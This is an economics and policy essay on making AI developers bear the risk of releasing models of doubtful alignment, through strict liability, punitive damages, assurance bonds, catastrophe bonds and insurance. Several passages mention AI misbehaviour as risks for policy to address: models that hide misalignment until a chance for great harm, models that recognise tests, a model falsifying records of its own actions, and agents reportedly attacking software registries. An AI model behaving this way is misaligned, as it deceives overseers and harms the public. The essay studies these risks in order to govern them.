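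But following the industry's usual practice isn't a complete defence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. They argue that courts could treat voluntary AI standards as a measure of reasonable care in the same way. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that developers have a plan for halting a system that proves too risky, and many developers appeared to have none. However, a developer that doubts its model is safe can write such a plan as easily as a confident one, so a court can learn little about the model from the fact that a plan exists.

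### When the developer cannot pay

Strict liability deters a developer only if it expects to pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analysed "judgment-proof" defendants, those that can't pay all the damages they may owe. Such a defendant pays nothing for harm beyond the value of its assets, so it takes too little care and goes ahead with activities it would otherwise avoid.

| Most that victims can collect | Expected payment, confident developer | Expected payment, doubtful developer | Highest risk at which a developer would still release |
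|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $50 billion | 4% |
| $250 billion | $0.25 billion | $25 billion | 8% |
| $200 billion | $0.2 billion | $20 billion | 10% |
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | 20% |

If victims can collect only $100 billion, the doubtful developer expects to pay $10 billion and keep $10 billion, so it releases. Since the confident developer releases too, the regulator can't tell them apart. The doubtful developer also has no reason to test, because it would release a bad model anyway.

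As with the warranty, deterring the doubtful developer takes more than $200 billion. Even $250 billion would not deter every developer that should stay off the market. One with an estimate of 6% would release, at an expected loss to society of $10 billion.

Shavell found that this problem affects precautions less under negligence. A $3 billion repair that lowers the doubtful model's risk from 10% to 8% would spare society an expected $10 billion of harm. But if only $100 billion can be collected from a strictly liable developer, the repair saves the developer only $2 billion in expected payments, so it doesn't make the repair. If a court would excuse any developer that had made the repair, making it saves the developer its entire expected payment of $10 billion (10% of $100 billion). But the developer then releases a model with an 8% risk and owes nothing if it fails.

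### Can a trillion-dollar company pay?

A disaster can easily cost more than a company can pay. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. He doubts that any AI company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale.

Anthropic might be unable to pay for the $500 billion of harm in the example, even though investors value the company at about $1.5 trillion. That valuation depends on expected profits, which could fall after a serious incident if customers left or the government ordered the model off the market. Victims might also have to share the remaining assets with suppliers. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing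 over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. If $250 billion of assets survived an incident, and the non-cancellable commitments of about $414 billion ranked equally with the victims' $500 billion in claims, the victims would collect about $137 billion.

Losing the company's value deters its owners, though, whether that value goes to victims or disappears, because they lose it either way. An incident that cost shareholders more than $200 billion would deter the doubtful developer. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a fall of about 13%, so on the example's figures the largest developers probably have enough to lose.

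Those figures may overstate how easily liability deters a large developer. A flagship model could be worth much more than $20 billion to a company of that size. If release were worth $150 billion, a 10% chance of losing the company would only just balance the gain. A developer that expects to fall behind its rivals if it waits also has less to lose by going ahead. A small developer is even harder to deter, because one worth $50 billion has an expected loss of at most $5 billion at a 10% risk.

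### Other ways to avoid paying

Even a developer with enough money to cover the damages may not expect to pay them in full. The doubtful developer will release if it expects to pay less than 40% of the damages, and it has several reasons to hope it will pay that little.

Victims must first prove which model harmed them. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model behind its break-in until OpenAI came forward. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a software registry, to pause new sign-ups. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. Victims of an attack that left fewer clues might never find out whom to sue. Kierans and colleagues note that courts struggle to tell a doctor's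 mistake from a fault in the AI tool the doctor used, even when the tool is known.

Lawsuits are also slow. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and the US Supreme Court ruled on the punitive damages in 2008. A developer that discounts future costs by 10% a year would treat $500 billion due in ten years as about $193 billion today, which is just too little to deter it. Courts can add interest to make up for the delay, but executives who expect to leave before the payment is due may not care.

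The government might bail out the developer, as the United States did with the insurer AIG in 2008. If the doubtful developer expects taxpayers to cover more than 60% of the damages, it will release. Developers can also try to pass the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider's new terms, under which business customers are "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. An injured outsider could still sue the developer, but with a suitable contract, the developer could then recover what it paid from its customer.

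The worst disasters would leave no working courts, or nobody to sue, so a developer that feared only human extinction would expect to pay no damages. Its staff would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but their own lives are a tiny part of the total loss.

Several modest reductions can have the same effect as one large one. If victims win 70% of cases, taxpayers cover a fifth of the damages, and the developer can pay 70% of the rest, the doubtful developer expects to pay only $19.6 billion, so it releases.

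### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed charging developers for risking disasters that nobody could pay for afterwards. A fault that could cause such a disaster may cause smaller accidents first. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in those smaller cases to reflect the uninsurable harm the developer had risked. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but he would drop that requirement.

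Suppose the doubtful model in the example has a 50% chance of causing a $1 billion accident as well as its 10% chance of causing the $500 billion one. At most one of them can happen, and only $100 billion can be collected. Victims of the larger accident would be $400 billion short, an expected shortfall of $40 billion. A court could recover that expected shortfall by awarding $80 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, which is five times as likely. The developer would then expect to pay $50.5 billion in total and would not release the model.

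If small accidents are five times as likely as disasters for both kinds of developer, then $80 billion is the right award for both, and the court wouldn't need to know which kind it was dealing with. The confident developer would expect to pay only about $0.5 billion. The court would still need to know that ratio and the size of a disaster that hasn't happened, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

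The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be valid if they were much more than nine times the compensation. At nine times, the small accident would cost the developer $10 billion. Its total expected payment would be $15 billion, so it would release.

A developer that found a small accident in its own logs could also save $80 billion by keeping quiet. The proposal depends on small accidents happening. If a misaligned model behaved well until it had the chance to do great damage, courts would have no earlier case to rule on.

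### Making rivals pay

If a developer caused more damage than it could pay for, Friedman would make its rivals cover the rest, as American insurers cover for a failed competitor through state guaranty funds. A formula would set each rival's share according to its riskiness, using figures such as computing power, model size and revenue.

With four equal rivals and $100 billion collectable from the doubtful developer, each rival would owe $100 billion after an incident. The doubtful developer still expects to pay only $10 billion, so it still wants to release. But each rival also expects to lose $10 billion if the release goes ahead, so together they would gain $40 billion by stopping it, twice what the release is worth.

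Friedman expects companies in this position to share safety tools, agree on standards and arrange audits. The American nuclear industry offers some support for this. Since 1975 federal law has made all reactor operators contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. But fear of tighter regulation probably mattered more than having to share accident costs. Power companies also mostly served separate regions then, so they had few commercial secrets to keep from each other.

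AI developers compete directly, so a doubtful developer has strong reasons not to show a rival the training records that the rival would need to judge the risk. The rival would also profit from blocking the model whether or not it was aligned, so a regulator couldn't rely on the rival's warning alone.

Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that companies could cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, but this may be hard to get. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, answered the industry's request for an exemption with "no, no, no".

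Another weakness is that the formula for riskiness uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would have little force if courts rarely found developers liable. To stop developers from relying on their rivals' money, he would normally make the one responsible for the harm spend everything it had before its rivals paid. He would consider an exception for a company close to a major safety breakthrough, but a doubtful developer could easily believe it qualified.

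### A strict-liability bill and better records

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures published in July, would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. In an earlier statement to the US Senate, Mackenzie Arnold recommended limiting strict liability to attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

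Under the model bill, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that its AI model had acted on its own. A contract that made customers reimburse the developer would be void. If one developer had built its model on another's, victims could collect the full amount from either.

These provisions would remove the contractual escape route and the difficulties with negligence. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The bill also does not address a developer's inability to pay, because it requires no insurance, deposit or minimum assets and exempts passive investors. If at most $100 billion could be collected, the doubtful developer would still release its model.

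The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a separate model bill, would instead treat AI models as products and let victims sue over defects. Courts would consider the developer's testing, its security and how well people could control the model when deciding whether it was defective. Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. A court could assume that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer, so a developer could no longer hide bad records by claiming to have none.

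Kierans and colleagues want developers to document unexpected abilities and safety measures throughout training. They argue that careful developers would benefit, because good records would help them show they had taken due care. The doubtful developer would also have to keep records, but it could leave out its doubts, and a court would find that omission harder to notice than a missing file.

They also propose capping the liability of developers that a federal body has certified. A $100 billion cap would affect the doubtful developer's decision in the same way as having only $100 billion to lose.

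### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It expressly covers software, including AI. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a court still has to judge whether the model was safe enough.

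The directive makes that easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court can presume a defect. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Member states can no longer cap total damages for a series of identical products, which the 1985 directive allowed.

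But only individuals can claim, mainly for injury and for damage to property or data outside professional use. A bank that lost money couldn't use the directive. If individuals' claims came to less than $200 billion of the $500 billion, the directive alone wouldn't deter the doubtful developer. In most cases a developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might well make that argument about misalignment that no existing test could detect. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems, but abandoned it in 2025.

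The United States has no federal law on AI liability, so victims rely mainly on state negligence and product liability law. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says that courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites one case, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. California has barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but they can still dispute causation or argue that they took ordinary care.

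Several members of Congress want to make it easier to sue AI developers. One bill, the AI LEAD Act, combines negligence claims with strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects (Drug & Device Law, 2025). It would also let courts infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of what exactly went wrong (Congress.wiki). This comes close to treating the incident itself as evidence against the developer. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

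The same month, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack. A court would again have to decide which safeguards were reasonable and what the developer should have known.

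Congress could also remove some state rules. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the act would preserve generally applicable law, which presumably includes ordinary negligence. In November Trahan proposed a revision that would also let stricter state laws stand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard, while Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, wanted states to remain free to respond to new risks.

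### The dispute over a liability shield

Some lawmakers would protect developers from liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it until release, and publish a report on the model. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill.

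One argument for a shield is that companies invest more when they can predict what they may owe. Kierans and colleagues credit the US limit on nuclear operators' liability with encouraging nuclear power in this way. Strict liability can also block releases that are worth the risk, because the developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. If the doubtful developer's model were worth a further $40 billion to its users, releasing it would bring society an expected gain of $10 billion, yet the developer would still hold it back. This is a serious objection to full strict liability, but a shield would also protect releases with no such benefit.

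According to an October 2026 review on Mondaq, opponents argue that the threat of liability is what makes developers manage their risks properly. The opponents included some people in the industry, but the review named no one on either side.

In the two-developer example, the Illinois shield would make liability depend on what the developer believed, because recklessness roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A developer that privately put the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 10% and released anyway would probably be reckless. But victims would have to prove that belief, and the doubtful developer would release if it expected them to succeed less than 40% of the time. Its lawyers would also have good reason to tell researchers not to put their doubts in writing.

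## Would a bond that the developer can lose work better?

A court can order a developer to pay only after the harm, when the developer may be bankrupt or have found a way out of paying. An assurance bond avoids this problem because the developer deposits its own money before release and loses it if a stated event occurs.

The idea comes from environmental economics. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed that a firm whose work might damage the environment should deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it could do. A third party would hold the money in escrow, where it would earn interest. If the damage happened, the deposit would pay for repairs and compensate the victims. The firm would get the deposit back, with part of the interest, only if it could prove that the damage had not occurred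 or would not occur.

A bond shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Victims of an AI disaster have to persuade a court that a particular developer caused it, whereas a developer with a bond has to persuade the regulator to return its money, and loses that money if nobody can establish the facts.

Safety is easier to prove for an oil well than for an AI model. An inspector can check that a firm has sealed a well, and after that the well can do little harm. A model in use has no such end point, and a year without an incident is weak evidence, because the doubtful developer's model has a 90% chance of getting through one. A regulator that began at even odds would be only about 53% sure of a model after such a year. If it held out for real proof, it might never return any deposits. Both developers would then lose the same sum, and the regulator would learn no more than if they had burned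 the money.

Costanza and Perrings also expected the refund to give firms a strong reason to research the effects of their work. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, explains that such research matters most for activities without precedent, because there is no record from which to estimate probabilities and experiments done in advance are the only source of information. New AI models fit that description fairly well. But a developer that can reduce its deposit by showing that the worst case is mild will prefer experiments likely to show this, so the regulator again has to judge tests that the developer chose.

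### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose a developer deposits a bond and loses it only if a serious incident occurs. Like the warranty, the bond must exceed $200 billion to deter the doubtful developer, but the developer can't avoid the loss by going bankrupt because it has already deposited the money.

A deposit costs the developer money even if it is returned, because the developer can't use it in the meantime. Suppose the regulator holds the money for one year, and it would have earned ten percentage points more inside the company than in escrow. Each $100 billion of bond then costs either developer $10 billion in lost earnings, plus an expected forfeit of $10 billion for the doubtful developer and $0.1 billion for the confident one. Any bond between $100 billion and $198 billion now separates them, because the doubtful developer would lose money by releasing and the confident one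 would not.

Even with the smaller bond, the confident developer pays $10.1 billion of its $20 billion gain to prove itself. This cost rises the longer the regulator holds the deposit. The table ignores compound interest and assumes that the total chance of an incident stays the same.

| How long the regulator holds the bond | Smallest bond that deters the doubtful developer | What that bond costs the confident developer |
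|---|---|---|
| No holding cost | $200 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Six months | $133 billion | $6.8 billion |
| One year | $100 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Two years | $67 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Five years | $33 billion | $16.7 billion |

Both developers lose the same earnings on their deposits, so a long-held bond works mostly by being expensive. It also costs society something, but less than burning the money would, because others can borrow the deposit while it is held.

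A bond of the size Costanza and Perrings wanted would cover the whole $500 billion. At ten percentage points a year, holding it would cost $50 billion a year, and neither developer would release its model. The confident developer could afford the bond only if the holding cost were below 3.9 percentage points a year. Returning the money in stages would help, but a misaligned model that behaved well until it had a good opportunity might do its damage after the developer had got most of the deposit back.

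### Losing the bond to a failed test

The bond has to be so large because incidents are rare even with the doubtful developer's model. A regulator could instead tie the bond to an event that is common with bad models and rare with good ones. Suppose outside testers get a month with the model, and the developer loses its bond if they demonstrate a kind of misbehaviour that both sides listed beforehand, such as the model falsifying the record of its own actions. To use invented figures, say the testers succeed 90% of the time with the doubtful developer's model and 2% of the time with the confident developer's.

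A bond of just over $22 billion now deters the doubtful developer, which is the same as the penalty for a lie that the regulator catches nine times in ten. The confident developer expects to forfeit about $0.4 billion and loses about another $0.2 billion in earnings during the month. A large developer could feasibly deposit $22 billion, which is a little over a quarter of what Anthropic's share sale raised. If a failed test also kept the model off the market, a bond of just over $2.2 billion would be enough.

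The bond has to exceed $40 billion if testers catch 50% of bad models, and $200 billion if they catch only 10%. At 10%, the regulator would do just as well to wait for an incident. Nobody knows the real rate, and it would be lower for a model that recognises tests.

The regulator also needs someone to judge whether the testers have demonstrated misbehaviour, and that person should neither work for the developer nor stand to collect the forfeited money. Testers who received a share of each forfeited bond would search hard, but they would have reason to present a harmless oddity as misbehaviour. If the false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 20%, the confident developer would expect to forfeit $4.4 billion. Anti-doping agencies face a similar problem, so they divide an athlete's sample in two and keep half for a second analysis. A regulator could require a second team to reproduce the misbehaviour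 on a sealed copy of the model before anyone lost money.

Agreeing on the list may be harder than applying it. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alarm of June 2026. A developer in that position would argue that its model had broken no rule, and it would hire good lawyers because $22 billion would be at stake. If the doubtful developer expected to overturn half of its forfeitures, the bond would have to double to more than $44 billion.

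Developers could also prepare for the test by training away the behaviours on a published list, but the model may keep the underlying habit in forms the list doesn't cover. Testers could publish only broad categories and keep the scenarios secret, though they would need new ones after each use. A developer could also submit a cautious version of its model and update it a week later, so the bond would have to cover later versions.

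An incident is a cruder trigger for forfeiting the bond, but it is harder for the developer to prepare for. The parties argue about which model was responsible and how much harm it did, without having to define alignment.

### What bonds did to Texas oil producers

The best evidence on bonds in practice comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its owner should plug it with cement to protect the groundwater. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so some owners in Texas used to go out of business and leave their unplugged wells, known as orphan wells, to the state.

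In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to have a bond of either $2 per foot of well depth or a flat sum of $25,000 to $250,000 depending on the number of wells. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the law's staggered introduction. Starting in March 2002, each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and its renewal month depended on when it had first registered. Firms that renewed just before March were therefore much like those that renewed just after, except that they didn't yet need a bond.

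The main results below come from the online appendix to Boomhower's article.

| Outcome | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Firms leaving the industry | Renewals just before and after the rule began | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% a year |
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms that left | Departures before and after March 2003, when every firm had needed a bond | Down 65% |
| Violations of rules on water protection and plugging | Three years before and after the law passed | Down 25% |
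| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) per drilling rig | Five years before and after the law passed | Down 69%, or 51% measured against Louisiana |

The departures are the most convincing result, because firms couldn't choose their renewal dates. As one would expect, they were concentrated among the smallest firms. About 28% of the smallest fifth left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. The environmental results are less certain, because other things may have changed in Texas over those years. Boomhower looked for other new state rules that could explain these results and found none that seemed likely.

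Boomhower's thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), reports that 97% of bonded producers bought a surety bond, in which an insurer or a bank promises to pay the state if the firm doesn't, instead of putting up their own money. A safe firm usually paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, and one that looked risky could pay more than 10% to 15%. For five average wells, that might mean $330 a year for a safe firm and $2,475 for a risky one. The larger sum is roughly a tenth of annual revenue for a firm at the top of the smallest fifth.

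The firms that left were mostly the ones a regulator would want gone. They had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than the firms that stayed. About 22% of them faced plugging bills of more than twice their yearly revenue, compared with 9.5% of the firms that stayed. The remaining firms also seem to have become more careful, because most of the fall in violations and blowouts persisted when Boomhower excluded the departed firms from the analysis in his thesis.

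The Texas rule therefore separated good firms from bad ones fairly cheaply. But insurers did much of the sorting, using safety records and accounts that the state could also have examined. Texas had thousands of producers and years of accident data, whereas no insurer has comparable records for advanced AI models. The Texas results are therefore stronger evidence that bonds change firms' behaviour than that bonds reveal information only the firms have.

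Bonds also favour richer firms. A financially weak firm with sound wells could look as risky to an insurer as a careless one, and in Boomhower's model some good firms may be priced out. A new AI company with a well-aligned model and $1 billion in the bank couldn't post a $22 billion bond. If it stayed out of the market, the regulator would be wrong to conclude that it doubted its model's alignment.

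### Bonds that were too small

Mining regulators have required bonds for decades, but some bonds covered only a small part of the damage. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, it left water contaminated with cyanide and metals. The state held a bond worth a few million dollars, but the clean-up has cost well over $100 million.

Some coal companies deposited nothing, because American regulators could accept a promise to pay from a company that looked financially strong, an arrangement called self-bonding. Alpha, Arch and Peabody, three of the largest coal producers, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. They replaced most of them with outside guarantees as they reorganised, so the public avoided the worst losses. A trillion-dollar AI developer would probably ask for the same exemption, on the grounds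 that it is financially strong.

Bonds for oil wells have fallen short too. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared 13 states and found that in 11 of them the required bonds wouldn't cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. Even the Texas formula gives only $6,600 for a well of average depth, while NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts typical plugging costs at $20,000 to $180,000. In 2025 the Texas legislature passed another bill to make companies deal with their idle wells, according to Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025).

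On federal land, a company can cover all its wells in a state with a single bond of $500,000, the minimum given in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). That would pay to plug 25 wells at the lowest cost in NBER's range and fewer than three at the highest. In 2021 Congress set aside $4.7 billion to deal with orphan wells, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025).

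The shortfall exists partly because governments set these amounts under pressure from the firms that have to pay them. The amounts can also change with an election. Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle* notes that the Trump administration withdrew a 2024 bonding rule in 2025. Regulators of oil wells at least know roughly what plugging costs, but an AI regulator would have to defend its figure without having seen any disaster of the kind the bond is meant to cover.

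Bonds that are too small may still be better than none. The economist James Boyd reviewed American rules on bonds and similar guarantees and concluded that the rules could be improved but, on the whole, significantly increased both deterrence and the recovery of costs.

Firms can also avoid a liability by selling the asset that carries it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Five years after a sale, an idle well was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that hadn't changed hands. A developer could similarly license a model of doubtful alignment to a small company with little to lose. The bond should therefore cover the model no matter who operates it.

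### When investors put up the money

A developer that can't or won't deposit its own money could raise it from investors. Insurers have done this since the 1990s with catastrophe bonds, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors place money in escrow for a few years, and whoever is buying the protection pays them a high yearly return. If the disaster named in the bond occurs, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it.

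| Kind of bond | Who supplies the money | Who bears the loss if the event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance bond | The developer | The developer |
| Surety bond | An insurer or bank, which promises to pay | The developer if it can repay the insurer, otherwise the insurer |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | The investors |

A 2026 proposal for "AI risk bonds" would adapt catastrophe bonds to cases where AI models depart from their stated objectives or safety policies and cause harm. The developer would write its own trigger into the bond before selling it. The argument for leaving this to developers is that nobody can list all the ways a model may go wrong, and any official list would soon be out of date. Independent auditors would rate the developer and its trigger, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

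The proposal includes a pricing model. An investor can put one unit of money into a safe asset and get back *r*, or buy the AI risk bond and get back *R*, unless the trigger occurs, in which case the investor loses everything. If π is the chance of losing and *a* measures how much the investor dislikes risk, competition among investors should make the two choices equally attractive:

1 − e^(−*ar*) = (1 − π)(1 − e^(−*aR*))

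Suppose the safe asset pays 4% and *a* is 1. The confident developer's bond, with a 0.1% chance of loss, would have to pay about 4.2%, and the doubtful developer's about 27%. Above a 35% chance of loss, no return would be high enough to attract buyers.

A regulator could learn exactly what it wants to know from prices like these, but investors can offer them only if they already know which developer is riskier. If they don't, they will treat each bond as having a 5.05% chance of loss and demand about 14% on each.

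In the proposal's model, the AI system's impact is a number, positive if good and negative if bad, and the investor loses if it falls below a threshold. The return falls when investors expect a better average impact, and also when they become less uncertain about the impact, provided the average is above the threshold. For example, with an average of 1, a spread of 1 and a threshold of −3, the chance of loss is 1.8%. Raising the average to 2 reduces it to 0.7%. Halving the spread instead reduces it to 0.03%, because extreme outcomes become much less likely.

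The second result seems to give developers a reason to disclose more if disclosure leaves the average unchanged and only makes investors surer of what they already expected. But bad news also lowers the average. If a developer's files halved the spread but moved the average from 1 to −2, the chance of loss would rise from 1.8% to about 12%, and the developer would prefer not to disclose them.

More seriously, the model assumes that even the developer doesn't know the true risk. That is sometimes realistic, since OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. But it leaves developers in the model with no private information, so the model can't show whether bond prices would reveal any.

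Letting developers choose the trigger also causes trouble. The proposal's own formula implies that investors will accept a lower return when a trigger is too lenient or too narrow, because such a trigger seldom occurs and so seldom costs them anything. This contradicts the proposal's prediction that they will demand a higher return. Moving the threshold from −3 to −5 lowers the chance of loss from 1.8% to 0.25%, so the developer would pay less and the investors would be content. Victims of incidents too mild or too unusual to meet the trigger would lose out, and they have no part in the sale. A regulator would do better to set the trigger itself, at least in outline.

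### How much could the market cover?

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds for disasters such as an AI-run attack on the power grid. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, because the risk is new and hard to estimate. Developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% a year. If five large developers each spent $10 million a year, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral, the money available after a disaster.

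That is at most 0.1% of the $500 billion in the example. AI Frontiers says it is a starting point and the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still cover no more than 1%. But such coverage would matter a good deal to the victims of an incident causing $300 million of damage.

Larger bonds could affect the decision to release if investors could tell the developers apart. Under AI Frontiers' formula, the confident developer would pay 0.5% to 0.7% of the bond each year and the doubtful one 50% to 70%. A compulsory bond of just over $40 billion would cost the doubtful developer more than its $20 billion gain, while the confident one would pay less than $0.3 billion. If investors couldn't tell them apart, both would pay between $10 billion and $14 billion, and both would still release.

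The bond would have to be compulsory because a developer's willingness to buy one is poor evidence of confidence. If developers are liable for harm, the doubtful developer has more reason to buy, since each $1 billion of cover saves it an expected $100 million and saves the confident developer only $1 million.

### What the price would tell a regulator

Most investors can't judge whether a model is aligned, so under both proposals they would rely on specialists. The AI Frontiers proposal would combine assessments from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research into a Catastrophic Risk Index, and developers with worse scores would pay more. Under the AI risk bond proposal, auditors would certify that a developer follows the best current practice for managing risk, without predicting what its model will do.

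A bond price based on such certificates can't reflect much information beyond what they contain. The doubtful developer can follow good practice on paper and still have the worrying logs, and its bond would then look as safe as its rival's. The developer would also pay the auditor, as issuers paid the agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008. To address this, the AI risk bond proposal would assign auditors in rotation, ban them from selling other services to the same developer, and review their work at random. These measures would make it harder to buy a good rating, but they wouldn't give an honest auditor access to files the developer hadn't shown.

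The bond's price is also hard to interpret. Investors in existing catastrophe bonds have wanted an extra two to five times their expected loss, and AI Frontiers assumes four to six. A yearly payment of 12% could therefore imply an expected loss anywhere from 1.7% to 4%, and in the example, release stops being worthwhile for society at 4%. AI disasters would probably hit technology shares at the same time, so investors may want still more for a bond that loses money when their other holdings do. AI Frontiers suggests they could hedge by betting against those shares. It also argues that if nobody would buy the bond at a plausible price, that would itself be a warning, though buyers might stay away just because the product is unfamiliar.

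One advantage of bond prices over an auditor's report is that they can change daily. If investors could trade these bonds, a sudden fall in price would show that somebody with money at stake had become worried, perhaps before the regulator had heard anything, and would help the regulator decide where to look. But with only a few hundred million dollars of bonds in existence, few people would study them for a living.

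### Would developers take less care?

Investors' money can compensate victims without giving the developer any reason to be careful. Suppose the doubtful developer could halve its risk to 5% with a $1 billion repair. If it stood to lose its own $40 billion deposit after an incident, the repair would save it an expected $2 billion, so it would make the repair. If investors had put up the $40 billion at a return fixed for three years, the repair would save it nothing on the bond until it had to sell a new one.

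The record of existing catastrophe bonds gives little guidance, because an AI developer can make an incident more likely by cutting its testing, while the insurers that sell these bonds can't affect the chance of a hurricane.

AI Frontiers would deal with this by adjusting each developer's payment as its safety score changes. Under its formula, halving the doubtful developer's risk would cut the yearly payment on a $40 billion bond by $10 billion to $14 billion, far more than the repair costs. But the developer would get the reduction for anything that improved its score, even if the model were no safer, and would get nothing for a real repair that the assessors couldn't see.

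The choice of trigger also affects how careful developers are. A trigger based on court awards would be accurate but slow. One based on a measurable event, such as an AI model gaining access to resources above some limit, would pay quickly but might miss the disaster that happens. The bond could also pay out when industry-wide losses from AI pass a set level. Nobody would then have to prove whose model was responsible, but each developer would bear only part of the cost of its own carelessness. AI Frontiers suggests that a combination may work best at first, with a technical failure freezing the money and a court later deciding whether to release it.

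A regulator could also require two bonds. The developer would lose the first, $22 billion of its own money, if the testers demonstrated misbehaviour. Investors would buy the second and lose their money only after a disaster. After selling the second bond, the developer would still have its own deposit at risk, and so the same reason to be careful.

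## Can insurers learn what regulators cannot?

Investors who buy catastrophe bonds mostly rely on somebody else's opinion of the developer. An insurer can form its own. Before promising to pay for a developer's accidents, it can ask for test results, logs and interviews with staff, and it can refuse to cover a developer that won't provide them. If it misjudges the developer, it loses its own money. The hope is that it will therefore look hard, and that the regulator can read its verdict in the premium. (Premiums are normally private, so the regulator would have to make insurers report them, along with any refusals.)

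The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. It now belongs to the German company Munich Re, and in March 2026 it began selling AI liability policies to small businesses, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The policies are meant for modest accidents, such as water damage after a customer follows a chatbot's instructions for installing an appliance.

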